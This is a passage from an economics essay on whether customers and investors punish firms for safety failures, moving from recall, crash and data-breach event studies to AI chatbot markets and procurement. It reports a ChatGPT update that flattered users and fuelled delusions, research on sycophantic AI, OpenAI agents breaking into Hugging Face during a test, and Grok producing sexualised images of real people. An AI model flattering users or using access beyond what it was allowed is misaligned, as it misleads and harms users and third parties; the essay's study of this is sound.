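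Their usual method is the event study. It assumes that a company's share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Researchers use several months of ordinary trading to work out how the shares usually move with the stock market, predict their return for the days around the event, and compare the prediction with what happened:

Abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Suppose a company worth $10 billion usually rises and falls in step with the market. On the day it announces a recall, the market rises by 0.5% and the company's shares fall by 1.5%. The abnormal return is −2%, so investors think the news has cost the company $200 million. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days captures reactions to news that leaked early or that investors were slow to absorb, but it also picks up the effects of more unrelated news.

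The $200 million covers everything investors expect the company to lose, including repairs, lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost sales. It leaves out whatever they had already expected. If they thought a recall had a probability p and would cost C, the share price already included a loss of p × C, and the announcement takes off only the rest:

Fall on announcement = (1 − p) × C

So a recall that costs $250 million, but that investors had thought 20% likely, would produce the $200 million fall in the example.

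### Car recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied this method to drug recalls and to car recalls from 1967 to 1981. They estimated that a recall reduced the company's value by about twelve times the recall's direct cost. Some economists took this as evidence that investors punish companies for dangerous products severely enough to make further regulation unnecessary.

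Lost customer trust may explain only part of the excess loss. Bromiley and Marcus (1989) point out in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* that a surprise recall may lead investors to expect more recalls. The shares would then fall by more than the cost of the present recall even if no customer left.

Studies also disagree about whether recalls lower share prices. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls in a paper with the same title and found no statistically significant fall. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) reviews several studies, and theirs was the exception. For example, Pruitt and Peterson (1986), in *Security price reactions around product recall announcements*, found that share prices kept reacting for about two months.

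Bromiley and Marcus found something closer to the opposite. From 147 major recalls by American carmakers in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, they studied the 91 that the Wall Street Journal had given no hint of in advance. Over the whole sample, share prices rebounded about a week after the announcement, cancelling most of the loss. Lasting losses occurred mainly at Chrysler, which was financially vulnerable, and in 1977–78, when the government's road safety agency enforced the rules so vigorously that carmakers recalled more cars than they built. A 1974 law had made carmakers pay for all repairs during recalls, but it can't fully explain the 1977–78 losses, because it still applied in 1982–83. Investors seem to have taken recalls most seriously when the government was enforcing safety rules most vigorously.

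*The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan's thesis at the University of California, has the largest of these samples, with 201 American recalls from 1980 to 2016. The average abnormal return was not statistically significant over either five or eleven days, and it did not depend on the state of the stock market.

This is weaker evidence against a penalty than it sounds. If a carmaker's shares typically move by 2% a day for reasons unrelated to recalls, that noise grows to about 4.5% over five days, and averaging over 201 independent recalls reduces it to about 0.3%. A researcher then could not reliably detect an average loss smaller than about 0.6%, which is $300 million for a company worth $50 billion.

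Managers may not notice a loss that researchers struggle to find, so it may not deter them. Bromiley and Marcus argue that an engineer or product manager sees a handful of recalls, not the average across 91. They cite a Ford finance officer who watched the share price during the scandal over the Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank. The price fell the day a jury acquitted the company in one trial, and it rose after Ford announced a quarterly loss and a large dividend cut. The officer concluded that share prices were an unreliable guide to how the company was doing.

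Even managers who know the average loss from a recall have to multiply it by the chance that a defect will lead to one, then compare the result with what they save by leaving the defect alone. Bromiley and Marcus did this calculation for a company that had to recall 1.5 million vehicles. They concluded that the stock market deters carmakers from selling defective cars only if enforcement is vigorous and a recall is very likely.

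Buyers' behaviour measures lost trust more directly. Two studies from the early 1980s, which Freedman and colleagues summarise, found that a recall reduced demand for the recalled model and for other makers' cars of a similar size, but not for the maker's other cars. Buyers seem to have reacted more to the type of car than to its maker.

### Plane crashes

Airlines are a useful test because insurers pay most of the direct cost of a crash, but airlines cannot insure against passengers choosing another airline.

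In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after airline accidents with the demand expected had there been no accident. Before US airline deregulation in 1978, accidents had little or no effect on demand. After deregulation, they found weak signs of a temporary loss, worth about 15% of one month's revenue. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the average loss was only about $4.5 million, which would be $45,000 per death for a crash that killed 100 people. Borenstein and Zimmerman judged the loss to be quite small compared with the total cost of a crash to society.

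Perhaps passengers and investors are lenient only when the airline was not to blame. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) tested this by separating crashes caused by pilot error from the rest. *The Flight from Equity*, a 1987 article in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*, gives the figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 56 fatal crashes between 1964 and 1979. The airline's shares fell by an average of 2.4%, or $7.3 million, after the 31 crashes due to pilot error, but did not react to the other 25.

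Mitchell and Maloney estimated that higher insurance premiums accounted for 34% of the loss. They attributed the rest, about $4.8 million per crash, to lost business and goodwill, and concluded that passengers can recognise less safe airlines and avoid them. But they inferred this from share prices, and when Borenstein and Zimmerman studied demand directly, they found little sign of passengers leaving. Investors may instead have been worried about regulators or the quality of the airline's management. Official investigators often take months to establish the cause of a crash, so investors who reacted within days were partly guessing who was at fault.

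The article in *Regulation* used these results to argue against regulating airlines again, on the grounds that the market already punishes carelessness. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein also found large movements in airline share prices after accidents, but they attributed them to short-term traders and concluded that such movements do not directly motivate airlines to be safer.

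Aircraft makers lost more than airlines did. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) studied 76 crashes between 1966 and 1981. In the 19 where the manufacturer appeared to be at fault, it lost an average of 3.8% of its value, or about $21 million. Chalk tried to separate the effects of the market from those of courts and regulators, and concluded that courts and regulators could not explain the whole loss. Airlines, the manufacturers' customers, employ engineers and order aircraft by the dozen, so they can judge a design fault better than passengers can.

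Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, but it is hard to learn from the MAX how many passengers would have paid more, or travelled at a worse time, to fly on something else. Regulators grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, so passengers had no chance to avoid it. When American regulators let it fly again in November 2020, the pandemic had already emptied most flights. Avoiding a particular aircraft is also harder than avoiding a particular car, because passengers choose a flight by its price and time, and the airline can change the aircraft after they have paid.

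### When rivals share the penalty

In 2007 American toy companies recalled large numbers of toys, almost all from China, mostly because the paint contained too much lead. Freedman and colleagues used monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007 to study how parents responded. About 78% of the toys recalled that year were no longer on sale, and shops removed the rest, so any fall in sales came from parents drawing conclusions about other toys.

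Manufacturers' Christmas sales fell by about 30% for the types of toy they had recalled. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing also sold about 25% less than in earlier years. The weakening economy could explain some of the decline, but book sales were flat and video game sales rose by 43%, so Freedman and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the recalls.

Parents did not avoid every toy that resembled a recalled one. The table shows how adjusted Christmas sales changed after two of the most publicised recalls, those of RC2's Thomas the Tank Engine trains and Mattel's Dora the Explorer figures.

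| Toys | After the Thomas recall | After the Dora recall |
|---|---|---|
| Same maker, brand and type | −58.5% | −53% |
| Same maker and type, other brands | Similar fall | −38% |
| Same brand, other makers | More than −40% | More than +40% |

Thomas toys are mostly trains and accessories, whichever company makes them, so parents either suspected them all or could not remember which ones RC2 had recalled. The other Dora toys included umbrellas and a toy kitchen, and parents who still wanted a Dora toy seem to have bought those instead.

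An event study of the 2007 toy recalls would have missed most of the damage to toymakers' shares. Shares of toymakers with a recall that year fell by 25.6% between late May and the end of December, compared with 7.6% for toymakers without one. Yet the average abnormal return around 13 recall announcements was only −0.4% over three days, which is not statistically significant. The largest one-day fall was 9.1%, for RC2 after its second Thomas recall, but over eleven days the fall was 3.2% and not statistically significant. Freedman and colleagues think investors gradually came to see a problem with the whole industry. Some investors may have worried more about the cost of new rules, which Congress passed in 2008, than about lost sales.

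Rivals also suffered in the Volkswagen scandal, although the harm fell largely on people other than Volkswagen's customers. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated pollution tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, compared the other German carmakers with unaffected ones and estimated that buyers valued the German companies' cars at $2,057 less on average, which reduced those companies' annual sales by 34.6%. These estimates imply that buyers switch very easily. If a typical car cost $50,000, a 4% fall in its value to buyers would have reduced sales by more than a third. A review of recall research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) also cites studies that found harm to rivals' share prices and to brands from the same country.

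A firm that shares the penalty with its rivals has less reason to prevent a failure. Suppose ten firms each have a 10% chance of a public failure every year. A failure costs the firm responsible $28 million and each of the other nine $8 million, for a total of $100 million. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year would halve a firm's chance of failure. It would reduce the industry's losses by an average of $5 million a year, but the firm's own losses by only $1.4 million, so the firm does not buy it.

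If all ten firms bought the safeguard, each would spend $3 million and avoid losing $1.4 million from its own failures and $3.6 million from its rivals' failures. They have a good reason, then, to agree on a common standard, as Freedman and colleagues suggest for toymakers. But any one firm could save a net $1.6 million by secretly leaving the safeguard out, so the agreement works only if somebody inspects.

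This reason for cooperating disappears if customers who leave one firm go to another. Rivals then profit from a failure and would rather advertise it than help to prevent it. Even where firms share the penalty, they gain from a standard only to the extent that it prevents failures that frighten customers or investors. An AI industry standard on cyberattacks would mostly protect people who are not the industry's customers, unlike a toy industry standard on lead, which protects the people who buy toys and their families.

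### Data breaches

Data theft is the closest of these cases to AI, because the product is often software and customers cannot judge its security by using it. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, start by observing that a successful attack need not damage a company's reputation. If everyone already knew how well the company protected its data, an attack would be bad luck and nobody would learn anything new from it.

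One study covers 307 attacks between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders stole personal information from 224 American companies. For the 165 attacks in its share-price analysis, the average abnormal return was about −0.8% over three days and −1.1% over eleven, so share prices did not rebound quickly as they did after car recalls. The three-day loss was 1.1% when the attackers took financial information, such as card numbers. When they took only other personal information, it was 0.2% and not statistically significant. The difference between these losses is uncertain in the raw averages, but clearer after adjusting for industry and year.

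Customers can notice a stolen card number when a strange payment appears on their bank statement, but a stolen private conversation may leave no such sign. On this evidence, investors would expect the stolen conversation to cost the company much less than the stolen card number.

Kamiya and colleagues also give a much more dramatic figure, but it covers only the 75 attacks after which the share price fell. Shareholders lost $104 billion after those attacks, and the companies' known out-of-pocket costs were only about 1% of that. Shares fall on roughly half of all days for no particular reason, so adding up only the falls would produce a large total even if attacks had no effect. The 1% counts costs as zero for most of the 75 companies, because they had no cost figures. For the 21 companies with cost figures, known costs were about 7% of the loss. A few huge companies also dominate the total,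 since the average loss was $1.4 billion but the median was $259 million.

Sales are a better guide to what customers did. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost financial information with similar companies that had not been attacked, over the three years before and after the attack. Sales growth fell by about 3.2 percentage points, mostly among large companies and retailers, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Average return on assets did not change significantly. As with toys, rivals suffered too, and their shares lost an average of 0.4% over three days and 0.9% over eleven.

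In late 2013 hackers stole card details and other personal information from Target, an American retailer, affecting 70 million customers. Its shares fell by 2.2% on the day it disclosed the breach, a loss of $890 million. According to NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*, Target's earnings before interest and tax fell from $5.52 billion in the year before the attack to $3.94 billion in the year after, while settlements and other direct costs came to $292 million. Not all of the fall in earnings was due to the breach, because Target was also losing a great deal of money on an expansion into Canada that it soon abandoned.

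The evidence that the penalty reaches the people in charge is better here than in the car industry. After an attack, the chance that a company's board explicitly monitored risk rose by 19 percentage points relative to similar companies. The bonus share of the chief executive's pay fell by five percentage points, and boards replaced some stock options with restricted shares, which reward risk-taking less. Total pay did not change significantly, so these changes altered the chief executive's incentives more than they punished past conduct.

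The financial effects can outlast the fall in profits. Research at Warwick Business School, reported in the security trade magazine SDM, found that companies' operating performance recovered after an attack, but they spent less on research and paid lower dividends over the next five years. A company that cuts research spending after a failure may end up with a weaker product as well as a damaged reputation.

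### What determines the size of the penalty?

Heavily publicized toy recalls reduced sales more than those that got little attention. Freedman and colleagues counted newspaper stories in the 30 days after each recall. Recalls with more than 100 stories led to large falls in sales, while those with fewer than 10 had no detectable effect. Parents cannot react to a recall they never hear about, however dangerous the toy. But all of the most heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so the effect of the coverage is hard to separate from that of the company's size.

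Customers also have to connect the failure with the right company. Manufacturers that recalled one type of toy sold more of their other types than manufacturers with no recalls. Parents may have reasonably decided the other toys were safe, or may not have known that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys. Freedman and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can exploit this confusion by announcing a recall under a brand's name instead of its own. Similarly, a business that puts its name on a chatbot may take the blame for a fault in another company's model.

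Customers can leave a company after a safety failure only if another supplier can serve them. In October 2007, 45% of Americans told a Harris poll that they would avoid toys from China, but almost every toy for young children was made there. Toys made elsewhere had between 2.5% and 4.9% of sales during the three years, and their share was lowest in 2007. Airlines that lost confidence in Boeing had a similar problem, because Airbus was the only other large maker of such aircraft and already had years of orders to fill.

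Studies disagree on whether a company's second failure does more harm than its first. Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls*, an article in the farming press, describes a study in which a second food recall within a year did less harm, because the company had shown that it could cope. Investors may also have already thought a second recall more likely, so less of its cost was news to them. But in Kamiya and colleagues' data, companies that suffered another cyberattack within a year lost about 2.5 percentage points more, although this estimate was no longer statistically significant once they added other controls. Investors may punish a second failure more if it suggests that the company has not fixed the cause.

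The meat recalls also hit small, specialised companies hardest, and some were more likely to go bankrupt after a single recall. A large company can absorb the loss and promote its other products, as the toymakers seem to have done. By the same reasoning, a chatbot scandal would threaten a company that sells little besides AI more than it would threaten Google, even if both were equally careless.

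## Do people who use AI choose the safer product, or leave after a failure?

OpenAI, a company that sells little besides AI, has had several public failures since the spring of 2025. It withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, faced lawsuits over users' deaths, and lost control of agents that broke into another company's computers. Far more people use ChatGPT now than before these failures.

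Americans say AI worries them. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from a firm that estimates app use, cites a Pew survey in which 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, and a Gallup poll in which 71% opposed a data centre in their area. Yet TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that record in June, while noting that public feeling about AI was getting worse.

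The polls are consistent with the record. People who fear for their jobs may still find a chatbot useful, and giving it up would not protect their jobs. People can also oppose a data centre without thinking that ChatGPT is less safe than Google's Gemini, and a safer company would win customers only if they believed there was such a difference between products. Some of the worried people were never customers, since about 43% of American phone users have never opened a chatbot app.

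Apptopia looked for signs of a backlash in its own figures. In August 2026, US downloads of the top eight chatbots were 28.3% below their March peak, and the number of daily users fell by 3.9% in a month. But downloads of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had nearly tripled in March, so a comparison with that month makes the decline look larger. There were still more daily users than a year earlier, and the time each one spent rose by 6.8% in August, excluding Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Apptopia suspects that some Americans dislike AI but expect to fall behind without it.

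In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of ChatGPT on some of its users. They had no description of it, unlike the South African students, who chose between health assistants from written descriptions.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled users' anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, admitted that some expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, and that OpenAI had gone ahead because the users who tried the new version liked it.

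Users' approval affected the model in both training and testing. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several criteria and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a criterion. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that adding them, along with other changes, weakened the main criterion, which had kept flattery in check. The company then ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings and habits of a small group given the new version with those of people using the old one. Users' preference for agreeable answers helped the new version pass. None of the tests that could have blocked the release measured flattery.

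Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four of them said that users in the test preferred the flattering version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about it.

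OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update once everyone had it. One jokingly asked whether to open a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Within two days of the release, the company had decided to withdraw the update.

This looks like a market working quickly, but only against flattery that was easy to see. OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too flattering, and kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. It remained the default until August without provoking a similar revolt, although the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

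The people who mocked the April update may also have had different tastes from most users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a small fraction of them could embarrass the company on social media even if the rest were content.

### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this preference experimentally in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how much 11 AI models flatter people who ask for advice. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

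They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read an AI's reply, which either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table shows the difference in answers between people who got the agreeable AI and people who got the critical one.

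| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

When the quarrel was their own, the chatbot's agreement changed people's judgement less, but it improved their opinion of the chatbot at least as much. In the remaining experiment, some people believed a human had written the reply and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI thought less of the advice but were affected just as strongly, so labelling advice as AI-generated would not protect people.

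The comparison exaggerates how much people like flattery. Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (2025). A tactful chatbot that mentioned the other person's point of view might have scored better. The researchers had no neutral version to compare, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. They also asked people whether they would return, but did not observe whether they did. OpenAI's A/B test partly fills these gaps, because it recorded real visits and compared two versions that were both meant to be pleasant.

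Protection from flattery is a "reverse" quality for users who enjoy being flattered, so a careful company loses sales by providing it. This is worse for the company than providing a safeguard that customers take for granted, which doesn't drive anyone away.

The company in the earlier example had 1 million customers, earned $100 a year from each and gained $1 million a year by halving the chance of a public failure. Suppose the change needed to do this also makes its chatbot less agreeable, and 2% of customers leave for a more agreeable rival. The company then loses $2 million a year in revenue to gain $1 million. Even before counting the cost of the change itself, it would lose money if more than 1% of customers left.

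Users also have trouble noticing flattery. Participants who got the agreeable chatbot called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as those who got the critical one. The other person in the quarrel was also affected, but never saw the conversation. When participants wrote that person a letter, 75% of those with the critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the agreeable one.

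Cheng and colleagues suggested in the earlier version that people might change their minds once they could see that a chatbot was flattering them. The reaction to ChatGPT's praise for the cereal café fits that idea. Publishing flattery scores for chatbots might therefore help, as hygiene grades helped diners choose restaurants, but only if users preferred the franker chatbot after seeing the scores.

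### What a safer ChatGPT cost OpenAI

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's media group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend.

OpenAI's managers thought the new version was falling behind competitors. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. According to four employees who saw the message, he wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health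 problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The company let users choose its personality and announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

Outside estimates suggest that any loss was small. Apptopia's January 2026 brief found that the average user spent 6.4% less time in ChatGPT's app in December 2025 than in June. GPT-5 may have caused part of this, but time per user had begun to fall before its release. Gemini was also improving quickly, and the number of people using chatbots worldwide grew by 81% over the same months. New users who open an app only briefly would lower the average even if existing users kept the same habits.

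OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested again beforehand, but only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, roughly 100,000 people, still used the model every day. They had to select it themselves, because GPT-5's successors were the default. This suggests that few people liked GPT-4o enough to seek it out, though OpenAI had made its newer models friendlier in the meantime.

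OpenAI denies that it tries to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. But return visits are a poor check on flattery, since the April update did well on that measure. Frequent use can also be a warning sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so the study does not show that ChatGPT harmed them. Either way, if a company judges its product by return visits, heavy use by some of its most vulnerable users will count as success.

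### Lawsuits, sexualised images and a break-in

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. By November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, and soon afterwards Muppidi reported in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that it had nearly 900 million.

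Growth like this could hide the loss of users who left because of the deaths. If 1% of its 800 million users had left for that reason, ChatGPT would have lost 8 million people, less than a tenth of what it gained in growing to 900 million. Market share is a more sensitive measure, and ChatGPT's fell. Its share of Americans' daily chatbot use on phones dropped from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, according to Apptopia's March 2026 brief.

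However, the decline began long before the first lawsuit. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the February brief, put ChatGPT's share at 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later. If the two sets of figures are comparable, ChatGPT lost about 12 points in the seven months up to August and another 12 in the next five. It lost share somewhat faster after the Raine lawsuit, but Gemini's share almost doubled in the same period. A new image model raised Gemini's ranking in the app charts in September 2025, Gemini 3 followed in November, and Google promotes the chatbot through Android and its search engine. Those are enough to explain the faster decline, and the figures give no evidence that the lawsuits contributed.

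In early 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Grok's share of daily use rose from 12% in December to 15.2% in January, its highest so far, and stayed just above 15% in February. Publicity about the images may have attracted some users. There was little reason to expect Grok's users to leave, because the victims were the people in the pictures, and users who wanted such images got a feature that more careful rivals refused to provide.

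Many users did leave later. Grok's share slipped to 13.5% in March, according to Apptopia's April brief. Apptopia's July brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), reported that Grok's daily users in America had fallen by 28.2% since April. Those who left seem to have been mainly casual users, because heavy users made up a larger share of those who remained. Competition is a more likely cause than disgust at the images, which would have had to act slowly. The proportion of Grok users who also used Claude nearly tripled between January and May. These estimates cover only Grok's own app and leave out people who used it inside X, Musk's social network, who might have reacted differently.

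OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test in July 2026. The break-in had no clear effect on ChatGPT's business either. Blacker (2026), in *GenAI Chatbots*, found that use of every major chatbot app in America except Meta AI was flat or down that month, and ChatGPT's daily users had already fallen by 1.7% in June. 吳 (2026), in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*, a Taiwanese report on figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, says that ChatGPT passed TikTok between July and September to become the world's highest-earning app for the first time. Tracked spending on advertisements in ChatGPT rose by 165% from the previous quarter, so the break-in doesn't seem to have driven advertisers away.

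A quarterly total might not show a two-week drop, and subscribers who cancel often keep their access until the end of the month they have paid for. But the victim of the break-in was another company, and ChatGPT answered questions as well in August as in June, so an ordinary user who read about it had no immediate reason to feel less safe.

### The rush to Claude

Users switched products in large numbers only once, over a military contract. On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed one instead. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude led the US download rankings by Saturday.

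Americans deleted ChatGPT's app almost four times as often on the Saturday of that weekend as on the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published by Sensor Tower. This 295% increase is the most widely quoted figure from the weekend. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days.

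The 295% jump in deletions doesn't show how many people left, because Lee does not give the number who delete the app on a normal day. The other figures imply a much smaller loss. ChatGPT's US downloads rose by 14% on the Friday, then fell by 13% and 5%, leaving them about 6% below Thursday's level. Daily users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but people probably use ChatGPT less at weekends anyway, and Lee puts the number only 2% below the previous week's. American visits to the website fell further, and on the Sunday were 17% lower than a week earlier.

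ChatGPT's US downloads recovered quickly and were 8% higher in March than in February, so the anger did not put off many new users for long. Its share of daily use kept falling, but it had been falling for months.

| Share of US daily use of chatbot apps, 2026 | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 4% | 10% | 13.1% |

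These are Apptopia's estimates, and the April figures come from its May brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Claude's share reached roughly 17% in May. Sensor Tower also found rapid growth but a smaller share, 10.3% at the end of May, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*.

Claude therefore gained much more from the dispute than ChatGPT lost, and its gains lasted longer. Many people added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. Apptopia reported in June that 65.8% of Claude's users in May also used ChatGPT, and concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. But a month later it reported that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days, whereas Grok users who tried ChatGPT or Claude went on to spend more time in Grok.

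It is unclear how much of Claude's rise came from the dispute. In its March brief, Apptopia attributed the app's success largely to a better product and to advertising campaigns, and said its position had been improving since late January. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January. According to EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, an Anthropic spokesperson said it was 42nd on 8 February and in the top 10 nearly every day after that. Lee's figures fit the spokesperson's account less well, because they show Claude rising more than 20 places in the week before it reached the top. By both accounts, most of the climb came before the final break with the Pentagon.

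Payment data show a similar pattern. Indagari, a firm that analyses card transactions by about 28 million American consumers, found that Claude's new subscribers rose most steeply between late January and the end of February. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* credits new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute. Even if the dispute caused all of Claude's increase in March, that increase was 6 of the roughly 15 points of market share Claude gained between January and May. The dispute's total effect could be larger, because some of the later growth may have come from people who first heard of Claude in the news.

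People who already knew both products also favoured Claude. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both services in December 2025, two months before the contract collapsed. By the end of June, 24.7% of them paid only for Claude and 5% only for ChatGPT. The dispute may have influenced some of them, but they were already paying for Claude before it.

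Claude's growth had stopped by the summer. Its daily users fell 7% in August, leaving them 12.4% below their June peak, and its downloads were 57% below their March level. It still had 14.4% of daily use, many times its share in January.

### Were users rewarding safety?

The protections that Anthropic insisted on would have helped people under surveillance and people in war zones, who were mostly not the people choosing a chatbot that weekend. If users switched to support those protections, they were rewarding a company for protecting others, which the self-interested buyers in economic models would not do. Switching cost them very little, since both apps have free versions. But some of them paid, and Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday.

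Politics explains the downloads of Claude at least as well as concern about AI safety does. President Trump had attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before it lost the contract, so people could have downloaded Claude to protest against him without having any opinion about AI safety. OpenAI also claimed that its own contract contained the safeguards Anthropic had wanted, according to 9to5Mac. Users who cared only about those safeguards had no reason to leave OpenAI unless they disbelieved that claim.

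On 24 February, three days before it lost the contract, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause development if its protections fell short. This weakened its policy on catastrophic risk, yet downloads of its app rose sharply the same week. Most of the new users had probably never heard of the promise. They were responding to a simple, heavily publicised story about one company that had refused and another that had agreed.

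In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its most powerful models over a disputed way of getting round their safeguards. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) suggests that this controversy helped Claude again, but the card payments it cites end in mid-May, so they cannot show how consumers responded. Apptopia's figures show Claude's use peaking in June and then declining, which does not support a second surge.

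The deaths, Grok's images and the break-in were also widely reported, so publicity alone was not enough. The Pentagon dispute also gave people an alternative. Every article about it named a rival that had refused the same contract, and that rival's app was free and already popular. Someone alarmed by Adam Raine's death learned that ChatGPT could be dangerous, but not whether Gemini or Claude would have answered Raine better. Car buyers behaved similarly after the 2013 crash test, when they rewarded the Subaru that did well far more than they punished the Jeep that did badly.

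Habit also makes customers less likely to leave. According to Apptopia's July brief, 86% of American chatbot users regularly used only one app in the second quarter of 2026. They have no everyday experience of a competitor, and would find it hard to tell from their own conversations that another chatbot was less likely to flatter them or mishandle a crisis.

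## Do companies and governments pay for safety when they buy AI?

A company choosing an AI model can employ specialists, try several models on its own work and write its requirements into a contract, which most chatbot users cannot do. It also tends to use more than one supplier. Dataiku, which sells software for working with different AI models, sponsored a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers, and 81% of them expected to rely on two or more providers of language models in 2026. A company with several suppliers can compare their models' failures and move work away from the model that fails more often.

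### From shortlist to contract

Large purchases usually start with a shortlist of models that look able to do the job. *How to Evaluate LLMs Amid Disruptions Like DeepSeek*, a guide from Gartner, a research firm that advises technology buyers, recommends comparing models on type, performance and cost-efficiency. Safety is not a separate criterion, though performance covers one part of it, accuracy. Gartner separately tells buyers to comply with their data security policies.

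The buyer's security staff then send each supplier a questionnaire asking where the model runs, who can see the data employees enter, how long the supplier keeps it and whether an outside auditor has checked the supplier's security. For a bank or a hospital, the answers can rule out most products before anyone has tested them. These questions mostly concern harm to the buyer and to people whose data it holds. A bank has little commercial reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon.

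Suppliers that pass go on to a trial. Atonement Licensing, a consultancy, allows 60 days for the tender and trial together, which is long enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. After the trial, the buyer negotiates a contract with the supplier it prefers.

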